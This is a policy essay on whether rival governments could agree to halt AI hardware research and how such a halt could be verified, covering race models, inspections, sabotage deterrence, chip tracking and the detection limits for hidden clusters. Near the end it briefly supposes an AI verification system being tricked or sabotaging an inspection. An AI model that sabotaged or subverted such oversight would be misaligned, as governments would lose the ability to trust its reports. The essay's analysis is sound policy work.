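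The game also changes if leaders think winning alone is dangerous. Suppose they value it at 2. A government then prefers to halt if it expects the other to halt, because 3 is better than 2, but it still prefers to continue if it expects the other to continue. This is a **stag hunt**, named after hunters who can catch a stag together but may each run off after a hare. If q is the probability that the other government halts, halting has an expected value of 3q and continuing has an expected value of 2q + (1 − q). Each government therefore halts if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do so.

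Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust problem of this kind. People who want to race assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, the race could also provoke a war between great powers, or end with nobody in control of the AI. Some company leaders now express similar fears. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for slowing the development of the most capable AI, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already in front.

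Chip research fits the stag hunt less well than superintelligence does. A faster chip is useful for weapons, science and business, and becomes dangerous only once someone trains a dangerous model on it. Leaders who feared superintelligence could still value better chips for their own country at 4. A limit on training would reduce the temptation to improve chips secretly, because a state would have to break a second rule to train large models on them.

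### When one country is ahead

The table treats the two countries as equals, but American companies have better chips. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leading country and a lagging one that each decide whether to pause work on superintelligence. Racing improves a country's chance of winning but brings a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. The outcome depends mainly on how bad the countries' leaders think a catastrophe would be compared with how good a safe win would be. A catastrophe rated 2 is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

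Their formulas give these thresholds when there is little uncertainty about the technology:

| Situation | Cost at which a joint pause is stable | Cost at which each would pause whatever the other did |
|---|---|---|
| Equal countries, winner takes all | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal countries, loser keeps 30% of the benefit | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Leader has an 88% chance of winning, winner takes all | 3.6 | 16.4 |

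The last row is higher because the laggard has a lot to gain by racing while the leader pauses. The leader gives up little by pausing, since it would probably win anyway. At costs between about 1.4 and 3.6, only the leader pauses. Sharing the benefits of AI lowers the thresholds because losing the race then matters less.

Roussel and colleagues think leaders' fear of catastrophe is rising, which would make a pause more likely. Their evidence is mostly opinion polls, open letters and new safety institutes, none of which shows how a president would weigh the danger against a Chinese lead. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

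*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes, by contrast, that fear of coming second keeps the players racing however large the catastrophe would be. A shared catastrophe hurts everyone, whoever causes it, so a government that expects its rival to take the risk anyway may see little safety in stopping. Pausing alone is attractive only if it lowers the overall danger, for example by making a careful developer more likely to win.

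### Other countries, lobbies and repeated choices

A halt on chip research would need more than two governments to take part. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan would also have to join, and each would be tempted to let its companies continue while the others stopped.

A halt could benefit a country but badly hurt some of its companies, which would lobby against it. Roussel and colleagues note that American politicians also face a presidential election every four years and may prefer whatever helps them sooner. But the uncertainty that follows a change of leader or social unrest can sometimes make arms control possible between adversaries, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, a summary of a 2026 book.

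Governments also make this choice more than once. Suppose each can see what the other did last year, and any breach ends the halt for good. A government that breaks the halt gets 4 in the first year and 1 in every later year, instead of 3 every year. With these numbers, halting is better for any government that values next year at least a third as much as this year. Almost every government does, so repeating the choice makes restraint much easier. Repetition helps less if one successful breach would bring a permanent lead, or if a breach could stay hidden for several years.

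### Does it help to know a rival's progress?

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that knowing more about competitors can make a race more dangerous. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a skill level and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is skill minus safety, wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended instead of causing a disaster.

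The results below assume that skill ranges from 0 to 2, and that each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster:

| What the teams know | Risk of disaster with two teams | Risk of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, including their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

When every team's skill is public, the leading team takes precautions in proportion to its lead, so it drops almost all of them if the second team is close behind. When no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, none can tell whether the race is close, so they all choose the same moderate level of risk.

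Adding teams usually raises the danger, but it lowers the danger if teams know only their own skill and skill matters much more than cutting corners. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. When skill ranges from 0 to 10, for example, the danger falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

The teams in the model choose once and cannot make agreements or respond to one another, which weakens what seems to be an argument against openness between rivals. Fudenberg and Koh let two firms adjust their speed continuously and found that hidden progress makes restraint harder. The longer a firm can conceal its work, the larger the lead it can build before its rival reacts. A halt on chip research would resemble this second model more closely, because each government could resume research if it saw the other doing so.

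In Fudenberg and Koh's model, AI becomes dangerous when it gets ahead of safety research, which advances at a steady rate. If the danger is low, the firms always race. If it is high, going slowly together is an equilibrium (neither firm gains by changing its behaviour alone) and racing is not. In between, both are equilibria. For two firms that start level, slowing down together is more profitable than racing if the yearly risk of disaster is greater than the extra profit growth from racing. A firm whose profits would grow ten percentage points faster in a race would therefore prefer slowing down together only if it believed the risk was above roughly 10% a year. Firms that also cared about harm to the public would slow down at a lower risk.

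### Inspections can reveal too much

Rival states often refuse inspections that could make a halt stable and let them escape a race. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that inspectors who can see whether a country is cheating may also see how to attack it or outcompete it. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection is thorough enough to reassure one side and limited enough to be safe for the other.

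In Coe and Vaynman's mathematical model, rivals could always make a deal if inspections revealed only whether a country was complying, no matter how much the rivals distrusted each other or were tempted to cheat. With perfect monitoring, neither side would be militarily worse off than without a deal, and both would save the cost of an arms race. The main obstacle in this model is that inspectors also learn things unrelated to compliance.

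Iraq is a clear example of why a state may resist inspection even after it has stopped its weapons programmes. By 1996 its government had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the places that inspectors most needed to see included his palaces and the offices of the agency that guarded him. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he was hiding weapons. Arms agreements between great powers, such as those on battleships between the world wars, have mostly covered weapons they could count without inspectors.

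This account predicts that, for chips, a cap on production would be much easier to agree on than a halt on research. Inspectors could count wafers and machines without learning how to make a better chip. But they would have to understand a process to find out whether engineers had improved it. A Chinese inspector at TSMC could take home the knowledge that American export controls are meant to withhold. Inspectors at a factory that also makes military chips might learn which weapons use the chips, how many of those weapons there are and how to disable them.

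Inspections would not be equally dangerous for both sides. Coe and Vaynman expect them to be safer in a country with a free press, at sites owned by civilian companies, than in a secretive country where the military runs the sites. A Dutch toolmaker would mostly risk its business. The Chinese government would have more to hide, especially at laboratories that also serve its armed forces, and so would the Pentagon in its classified programmes.

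Negotiators can sometimes make inspections less revealing. In the 1980s the United States designed a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was of a banned type without showing how the other missiles worked. A neutral laboratory could measure the speed of finished chips without seeing the circuit designs. This would enforce a limit on the speed of the chips that factories sell, but it would not show whether engineers were working on the next generation.

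Rival states also find it hard to stop together because AI has both military and civilian uses. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because these uses look alike and are spread throughout the economy. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI easier to recognise, for instance by giving it distinct hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts. The plan could make an arms race less secretive, but it would let everyone keep improving their chips.

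### What each government wants

Chinese leaders have expressed concern about AI's dangers, but they are also determined to catch up in hardware. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's Politburo that China should focus on mastering core technologies such as advanced chips, and he also called for systems to warn of AI risks. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative opposes technological monopolies and coercive measures that disrupt the AI supply chain. The government could support a dialogue on safety while holding these positions, but it would have to reverse its chip policy to accept a halt.

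Chinese commentators also suspect that safety is a pretext. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's rise. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an American columnist describes mentioning to a counterpart in Beijing how long Washington and Moscow had taken to cooperate on nuclear weapons. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." One unnamed person's remark is weak evidence of policy, but a halt under present conditions would give this suspicion some basis, because China would be unable to buy the best existing chips and forbidden to develop its own.

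The US government wants to keep its lead and has rejected global governance of AI, though it agreed to the 2026 dialogue. It has not decided how hard to press China. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) describes a choice between bargaining over technology controls and enforcing them strictly, and predicts a middle path.

Even people who favour talks mostly want something far smaller than a hardware treaty. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would limit the dialogue to exchanging technical advice and keep export controls out of it. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, considers a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but thinks one on the most serious risks is possible. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that the two countries agree in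 advance on warning signs, such as unusual growth in GPU use, at which developers would slow down. That approach suits AI models better than chips, because a new chip takes years to develop and a halt that began at the first warning would have little effect until much later.

### Staying ahead

Supporters of an American lead in AI doubt that any treaty would hold. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that hopes for a safety treaty seemed "fanciful", as quoted in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, by a former State Department specialist on arms control with Russia, argues that China is unlikely to make strong commitments on AI safety or keep them.

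The best argument for this strategy is that a large lead can give the leader time to work on safety. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader whose rivals are far behind can take more precautions than one in a close race. The United States could also keep its lead without ending chip exports to China. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes holding the American advantage in compute at a fixed level and allowing exports of chips that match the quality of those China can make itself.

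Sarah Kreps adds an argument for speed in the 2025 collection: she thinks the most dangerous period is before general AI arrives, when states are unsure what their rivals can do and may miscalculate. If she is right, a halt on chip research could prolong the danger. Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that racing already leads companies to neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument also depends on the race being fairly transparent, and governments that feared losing would have good reason to hide their progress.

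The main objection to trying to stay ahead is that it makes rivals more likely to race too. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) makes this argument and adds that supporters of racing may overestimate the benefits of winning. James Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even very advanced AI would probably not let a country destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike. If he is right, military power would still have limits, and continuing alone might be worth much less than racers imagine. But leaders who overestimate the benefits could still keep racing.

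### Threatening sabotage

Rivals might also restrain each other without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one country tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin with cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres.

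Deterrence of this kind changes the payoffs in the same way as inspection. If a rival had an even chance of stopping a project and restoring the race, continuing alone would be worth 2.5 on average, less than the 3 from a joint halt. Deterrence is appealing because neither country has to trust the other or admit its inspectors. Each needs only good intelligence and the ability to do serious damage.

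The main objection is that attacks could start a war or fail to deter. Karl Mueller points out in the 2025 collection that it is hard to deter a government from small, covert attacks if it expects to escape blame. The victim could also retaliate against the wrong country. A leader who wrongly believed that a rival was close to success might strike needlessly. A government that expected an attack would hide or fortify its facilities, making them harder to monitor.

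Chip research would be an especially poor target for sabotage. An attack can wreck a data centre during a training run, but engineers who lose a laboratory still know what they learned there, and circuit designers can work from copies of their files in another office. Chip factories are easier to hit, but the most important ones are in Taiwan, and bombing them would probably start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent.

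### Trade pressure for a more equal deal

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) start from the view that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. They want the United States to offer a mutual deal on the pace of AI and to use the threat of "throttling", a form of trade pressure, to bring China into it. China would then face a penalty for refusing and also have a reason to agree, whereas a demand that it simply stop would provide only the penalty.

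In the game at the start of this section, a penalty worth more than 1 would make halting China's best choice whatever the United States did. But once China halted, the United States would still get 4 by continuing and 3 by halting, so Chinese leaders could expect to halt alone and get 0. The threat can therefore produce a joint halt only if something also binds the United States, such as inspections of American companies or a promise that would be damaging to break.

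The threat could also fail for practical reasons. Export controls have already given Chinese chipmakers a reason to buy domestic tools, and more pressure could strengthen that reason. China can also retaliate, as it showed in 2025 by restricting exports of rare-earth minerals. And the threat could confirm a suspicion that American negotiators need to overcome, that the safety proposal is another move in the trade war.

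A fairer halt might let China catch up first. In one pattern in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firm that is behind keeps racing while the leader waits, and both slow down once they are level. For chips, American and allied companies would stop improving their designs while Chinese companies continued, perhaps with access to better manufacturing equipment. China would have a much stronger reason to sign, but an American president would have to defend giving up the lead that export controls were meant to protect.

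## How could a ban on hardware research be verified?

Even a halt on equal terms would last only as long as each government believed the other was keeping it. Inspectors could see more of a new chip's development as it moved from research to production. An idea for a better transistor may exist only in a notebook, but a chip on sale has passed through several large factories, and anyone who buys one can measure its speed.

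*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) gives the fullest list of verification methods. Aaron Scher, who also co-wrote the draft treaty, describes 28 ways to make a government more confident that a rival has stopped forbidden AI research. Eight are meant to expose or deter secret projects, twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors, five check what known AI chips are doing, and three keep dangerous models and methods from spreading. Only two of the 28 deal specifically with chip research, one through the software that engineers use to design chips and the other through the factories that make them. Many of the rest would suit any kind of research.

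### Chip design

Engineers design chips with specialised software, most of it from three companies. To have a chip made, they also need a process design kit, a set of files specific to one foundry's process that describes what it can produce. The foundry decides who gets the kit. Scher suggests that the software companies and foundries work with inspectors to supply these tools only to legitimate organisations doing permitted research.

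If foundries reported who received their process design kits, the files needed to design a chip for a particular manufacturing process, an inspector would have a list of design teams and the kits each had received. If a foundry had given nobody a kit for a new process, no outside company could be finishing a chip for it. But the list would not show what a team was designing, because engineers use the same tools for AI chips as for phone and network chips. The inspector would have to estimate a chip's speed from its design, and that design may be the owner's most valuable secret.

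Scher proposes an automated reviewer for AI code that reports only apparent violations, so that no foreign inspector reads the code. A similar program could calculate the peak speed of a chip design and report only whether it exceeded a limit. Inspectors would still need proof that the program had examined every design, and Scher lists the equivalent problem among the main difficulties for code review.

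These controls cover only designs intended for a cooperating foundry. Teams could still explore new designs in simulation, and a foundry in a rival state would supply its own design kits. Oversight of design tools would therefore restrain law-abiding companies much more than a government that intended to cheat.

### Factories and finished chips

Advanced chip factories are much easier to watch. Ansari reports that fewer than two dozen facilities worldwide could make chips finer than 14 nanometres in 2023, and judges it possible to monitor new factory construction with existing technology.

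Suppose an agreement allowed no AI chip faster or more efficient than Nvidia's B200. Foundries would submit each new AI chip design for checking before production. Inspectors would later pick finished chips at random and measure their speed, memory and power use. A laboratory would open a few of them to confirm that they matched the approved design. Chips of the same design are nearly identical, so a handful of samples would be enough. If a chip exceeded the limit, inspectors would have evidence of a breach even if they didn't know which research laboratory had the idea.

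A teardown destroys the chip, which is a problem for some kinds of verification. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, states that nobody can check the entire structure of a finished leading-edge chip and still use it. This matters little for a ban on better chips, because inspectors mainly need to know how the chip performs and can destroy a few.

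Performance tests would miss progress that reduced the share of faulty chips, which could let a factory sell the same product for less. Inspectors could compare the number of wafers entering the factory with the number of working chips leaving it, but chipmakers guard those figures closely.

Neuromorphic chips would need their own tests. A limit in FLOP/s does not fit spiking chips well, and many of these chips come from older factories, which number far more than two dozen. Ansari's ratings do not systematically cover this kind of hardware.

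### Laboratories and the people in them

Inspectors would have little to measure in a laboratory, so they would depend on people and records. Scher and colleagues count about 900,000 employees at ten large chip companies, but think only a few thousand researchers may be crucial. They suggest monitoring the companies instead of the individuals, because it would cost less and no small group could build an advanced factory alone.

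One way to monitor a company is to station auditors there. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher proposes the same for organisations whose permitted work resembles forbidden research. An auditor at a chip factory could ask why engineers were running a batch of test wafers and compare the answer with the company's declared plans.

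Inspectors could check research against a register of plans. Organisations would describe each project before starting it, and reviewers would reject the ones that broke the rules. Running an unregistered project would itself be a breach, so inspectors would not have to prove that it would have led to a better chip. Medical researchers already submit their plans for review before they experiment on people. However, nobody can reliably predict what research will lead to. A physicist studying how heat moves through thin films might have no interest in AI and still discover how to cool stacked memory.

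Inspectors could also interview researchers or search their offices under an international warrant. An official from the researcher's own country would attend each interview to prevent misconduct. Searches can work because researchers usually write down their ideas and results. A cheaper method is to have five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no forbidden research is under way, with penalties for lying. Scher thinks such statements would be useless against a highly competent adversary.

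#### Informers and intelligence

Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering to work best for finding secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty organisation could not copy this scheme exactly, because a government caught running a secret laboratory might never pay the fine needed to fund the reward. Scher and colleagues would offer informers and their families asylum. They are more hesitant about offering cash, because a government might think its citizens were being paid to betray it.

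The chance that somebody talks rises with the number of people who know. Suppose each has a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, and each decides independently:

chance of at least one report = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each person working on a secret project independently had a 1% chance a year of exposing it, the chance of discovery would be 87% a year with 200 people and about 10% with ten. In the simple game between two governments described earlier, cheating was no longer worthwhile once the chance of discovery reached one in three. A project with about 40 people would reach that in its first year. The 1% is only an illustration, and it would probably be lower in a military laboratory that had screened its staff for loyalty.

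Intelligence agencies would find some chip research easier to detect than AI research. Scher points out that data centres and chips are the only inputs to AI research that leave much of a physical trace. Developing a chip manufacturing process also requires clean rooms, lithography machines and a steady supply of chemicals and parts. Agencies could read scientific journals, as nuclear inspectors do, but this would mostly catch researchers who were not trying to hide their work. Scher also proposes requiring reviewers to approve papers before publication, which would leave agencies fewer papers to read.

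Making the research a crime would reduce the number of people to watch. Scher informally estimates that effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. Commercial chip research might fall at least as far, since companies could not sell the results.

Scher does not grade each of the 28 methods, but his comments on precedents and difficulties give a rough idea of how ready they are:

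| Method | What it could show about chip research | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower channels | Secret projects, especially large ones | Ready |
| Interviews and intelligence gathering | Secret projects and unusual purchases | Ready |
| Signed statements by employees | Breaches that staff are unwilling to cover up | Ready, but weak |
| Resident auditors | Undeclared work at known sites | Long used at nuclear plants |
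| Registered research plans | Projects that break the rules by accident | Used in medicine, and harder to apply here |
| Teardown of finished chips | Forbidden gains in performance | Technique exists, but inspectors need access to chips |
| Automated review of designs or code | Forbidden work at known companies | Similar tools exist, but nobody can yet prove that they check everything |
| Lie detectors | Whether an interview deserves a closer look | Unproven |

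The CIA and the National Security Agency require lie-detector tests of all their staff, although scientists have not established that the tests are reliable. Scher would use a bad result only as a reason to investigate further.

A government that could monitor researchers' computers and search their offices to enforce a treaty could use the same powers against political opponents. Whistleblower channels carry the least risk of such abuse, which is another reason to start with them.

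### A ban that takes effect at the factory

A few researchers can study a new material or circuit architecture with ordinary equipment and no unusual purchases, and their work may look the same as permitted physics or computer science until it succeeds. Scher and colleagues admit that small projects on alternative kinds of AI would be hard to find for similar reasons. Mass production is much easier to detect because it needs a huge factory.

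An agreement could allow research but forbid factories to make any AI chip better than those in production when the agreement took effect. Inspectors would check a few dozen sites instead of thousands of research groups. Professors could publish as before, and nobody would have to decide whether a paper on thin films counted as AI research. Much of the research would probably stop anyway, because chip companies would have little reason to pay for designs they could not sell.

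This would limit production more than research. Designers could still develop better chips and wait to produce them. Developing a chip can take more than two years, so a state with a finished design could begin production about that much sooner after leaving the agreement, provided the design suited a process its factories already used. A design that needed a new process would still require years of factory work.

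The agreement could narrow the gap by also covering process development, which resident auditors could observe at the factories.

### Checking chips that already exist

If inspectors missed a research project, they might still catch someone using the resulting chips, because a developer would need thousands of them to train a leading AI model. The checks used to detect this would also enforce limits on existing chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of mainly searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips, hidden data centres may be hard to find, and several smaller sites might be able to share one training run.

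The draft treaty would require a register of every cluster above its size limit, including chip serial numbers where available. Governments would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

Ansari rates the main methods as follows. A "near-term" method needs engineering but no fundamental research, and one that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype.

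| Method | Rating |
|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres in person | Currently deployable |
| Measuring a site's electricity use | Currently deployable for spotting large sites; near-term for identifying AI work |
| Recognising training from patterns in chip activity | Currently deployable if the operator cooperates; near-term if it does not |
| Register of chips | Near-term |
| Remote location checks | Near-term in software; tamper-resistant versions require R&D |
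| Counters on the chip that measure FLOP | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches built into the chip | Requires R&D |
| Training that starts only when several governments approve it cryptographically | Speculative |

In-person inspection is the simplest method. Inspectors visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart say governments could begin at once, but inspections require a lot of staff and access to the building.

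A remote location check times a signal to and from a chip, which cannot travel faster than light. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded message, and the chip returns a response that only it can produce. If the response arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres round trip, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Responses to several servers narrow the area. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. The method fails if someone copies the secret key that identifies the chip, and today's chips may not protect their keys well enough against a government.

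#### Meters on the chip

A counter on the chip would provide more information than the chip's location does. In one design, small security circuits spread across the chip hold an allowance that falls with each calculation, and the chip stops working unless an authority renews the allowance. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use less than 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

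Ansari cites estimates that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, which would then take another four years to become widespread enough. If work began now, they would be in place between about mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari expects that by about 2032 in a pessimistic scenario, or 2036 in an optimistic one, chipmaking may have spread too widely for governments to impose them.

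A halt on hardware research would slow this schedule further. Adding a meter means redesigning the chip, so the agreement would need an exemption for that work. Owners would also keep their old chips for longer without better ones to buy, so chips with meters would spread more slowly. Chinese inspectors also could not confirm that a meter inside an American chip did only what its designers claimed, because a full check would destroy the chip.

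Verification equipment outside the chip suits a halt on hardware research better than equipment built into it. Harack and colleagues think that inspectors could have some of this equipment, such as devices on network cables, after as little as several months of focused work. These devices do not need the most advanced manufacturing, so rival states could make them together in an older factory and watch every step. Scher and Thiergart describe a tamper-resistant processor that works alongside an existing chip and monitors it. They estimate that one version would take less than two years to design and test.

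#### What the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to find out what the chips are calculating. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the operator declare what each chip did and for how long. Inspectors would verify as much of this as they can, and the operator would have to show that the unexplained time is too short for a forbidden training run.

Larger data centres require more accurate monitoring. Suppose a site has 1,000 H100s and inspectors can account for 99% of the chips' time over 90 days. At half of peak 8-bit speed, the remaining 1% would allow about 8 × 10²² FLOP, well under the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴. With 100,000 H100s, it would allow about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, eight times the ceiling. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic. That accuracy would be too low for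 the larger site, and nobody has systematically tested the software against operators who try to mislead it.

### What 16 H100s can do

The draft treaty would let people keep clusters of up to 16 H100s, or anything equally powerful, without monitoring. An H100 can perform at most about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Scher and colleagues assume that a developer achieves half of that, which they call realistic but optimistic:

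16 × 0.5 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ = 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

Dividing each of the treaty's limits by this speed gives the time that such a cluster would need to reach it:

- **10²² FLOP**, above which training requires approval: 6.3 × 10⁵ seconds, or 7.3 days.
- **10²³ FLOP**, the ceiling for further training of existing models: 73 days.
- **10²⁴ FLOP**, the ceiling for new models: 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or two years.

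At that speed, the computation that went into DeepSeek-R1 would take about eight years. The limit on cluster size therefore makes it impractical to train a forbidden new model on an unmonitored cluster, but someone could exceed the separate limit on further training of existing models in less than three months. Scher and colleagues say the technical body might have to lower the cluster size limit, for example to eight H100s.

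Better algorithms would weaken the limit. If they reduced the necessary computation by a factor of three each year, then after three years an unmonitored cluster could achieve in 27 days what takes two years now.

The limit of 16 is a compromise. Few private individuals own a cluster of that size, and nobody would exceed it by accident by connecting a few old games consoles. A lower limit would affect more people and be harder to enforce. Even a limit of 16 would be difficult to enforce. The draft gives governments 120 days to bring every larger cluster under monitoring, but under a timetable in its appendix, they would not be expected to register the smallest of these until the second year.

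### The smallest cluster that inspectors could find

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how the main verification tasks become harder as the forbidden amount of computing shrinks. It concludes that inspectors could probably keep control of declared sites and newly made chips, but the search for hidden chips would fail first.

Satellites can identify large data centres by their electricity supply and cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that this works reliably only above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. Smaller data centres look more like other commercial buildings, and there are many more buildings of that size to check.

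| Size in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Could others find it? |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Very likely |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably, unless the owner deliberately hides it |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | Difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | Very difficult |

The times use the same assumptions as before. The last column combines the judgements of Koopmanschap and Barten with those of Scher and colleagues. The smallest cluster that satellites can reliably find is more than 600 times as large as the one the treaty would have to control, and could complete a forbidden training run in little more than a day. Governments would have to rely on sales records, mandatory reporting, interviews and informers for clusters between these two sizes.

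The figure of 10,000 is based on a single open study of a program that identifies data centres in satellite pictures. The program recognised every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed the four below that. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten warn that if a state tried hard to conceal its hardware, others could not rule out a hidden site of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents.

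Sales records give some idea of how many chips could be missing. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

Uncertainty about hidden chips would be greatest on the first day of an agreement. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, nobody could add to a hidden stock, and the chips in it would gradually fail. Halting development of better chips would also help, because the owners could not replace them with fewer, more powerful ones.

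### Military sites

Armed forces are unlikely to let foreign inspectors into their data centres. The draft treaty would allow sensitive sites to use more automatic monitoring and give foreigners less physical access. Scher and colleagues recognise that other members might find this unfair. If automatic monitoring could not show that the chips were being used within the rules, the operator would have to turn them off.

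Harack and colleagues suggest that governments keep AI chips away from other secret equipment, so that inspectors can see the chips without seeing the equipment. The Pentagon's plan to lease land on its bases for commercial data centres would do the opposite. Harack and colleagues also recommend research into data centres built in containers. Inspectors would check and seal each container and install monitoring equipment. The military could then move it to a secret place, and the inspectors would still know what the chips were doing.

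If a government suspected an undeclared site, it could ask for a challenge inspection. Under the draft, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and other members could search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. But the Executive Council would have to approve each one by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own bases, the places the other would most want to see.

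None of these proposals does much to reveal chip research inside a military laboratory. Scher and colleagues concede that governments may be unable to gather intelligence there and would have to rely on informers. Scher adds that leaders could publicly order their subordinates to report forbidden projects, even those a superior had authorised. In 1973, the director of the CIA similarly ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's legal charter. A military laboratory would also eventually need a factory to make its chips in large numbers. If inspectors tracked every AI chip from the factory, a rival would at least know how many the armed forces had received.

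### Trade secrets

Checking products also protects trade secrets better than checking research. A rival can already buy a finished chip and cut it open, so inspectors who did the same would learn little that a rival couldn't. They would learn much more from watching engineers develop the manufacturing process.

For data centres, Harack and colleagues propose a way to check secret computations without revealing them:

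1. Equipment in the data centre makes a short digital fingerprint of the data and code that the chips use. The fingerprint does not reveal the contents, but the operator cannot later substitute different ones without changing it.
2. The operator sends the real data, in encrypted form, to a neutral data centre that both governments have built and guard together.
3. A computer there confirms that the data match the fingerprint.
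4. It then runs tests to see whether the computation followed the rules, and releases only the result.

The verifying government could keep its tests secret as well, which would make them harder to prepare for.

In the Oxford study, Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computing cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including rapid algorithmic progress and AI training spread across many small sites. The weak point is the neutral data centre, which would hold some of the most valuable secrets in the world. Scher and Thiergart call such a facility "a tall order", and Harack and colleagues say engineers still need to work out how to protect it from every government involved.

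The fingerprint scheme would show whether a data centre was training a forbidden model. It could also check a chip design, if the designers worked on monitored computers and the governments agreed on a test for whether a chip was too fast. It would not reveal work that engineers did on other machines or at a laboratory bench.

### Research by AI systems

Many of these methods depend on people who can talk, quit or refuse an order. Scher expects AI systems to do much, perhaps all, of the research on AI by the time an agreement takes effect. Forbidden research would then need computers but hardly any experts. A secret project might involve so few people that interviews and whistleblower rewards would achieve little.

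One of Scher's proposals is to monitor what people ask AI models to do. AI companies already use software to detect forbidden requests, and they could also forbid requests for help with chip design or AI research. A stricter rule would let chips run only approved models. Governments could also prevent the creation of the most capable research models, for instance by limiting code to 5% of a model's training data and setting a maximum score on tests of research skill. Monitoring the use of AI models would raise fewer objections than spying on human researchers.

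These measures have serious weaknesses. Because a model can run on a small number of chips, monitoring would give real assurance only if it covered nearly every suitable cluster. Nobody can yet prove that a model cannot do a certain kind of research, and developers cannot reliably remove a skill once the model has it. Scher and Thiergart suggest training models to refuse to help break international agreements. They think this would probably be feasible for 2024 models after a few years' work, but perhaps extremely difficult for more capable ones.

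AI systems could also help inspectors by reading far more code and design files than human reviewers could. But the two governments would have to agree on a system they both trusted, and make sure that nobody could trick it and that it would not sabotage the inspection.

This problem affects chip research less than software research. An AI system that discovers a better training method can use it immediately on the chips it already has, but if it designs a better processor, someone still has to make thousands of the new chips in factories that inspectors can visit.

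## What do earlier limits on military and dual-use technology show?
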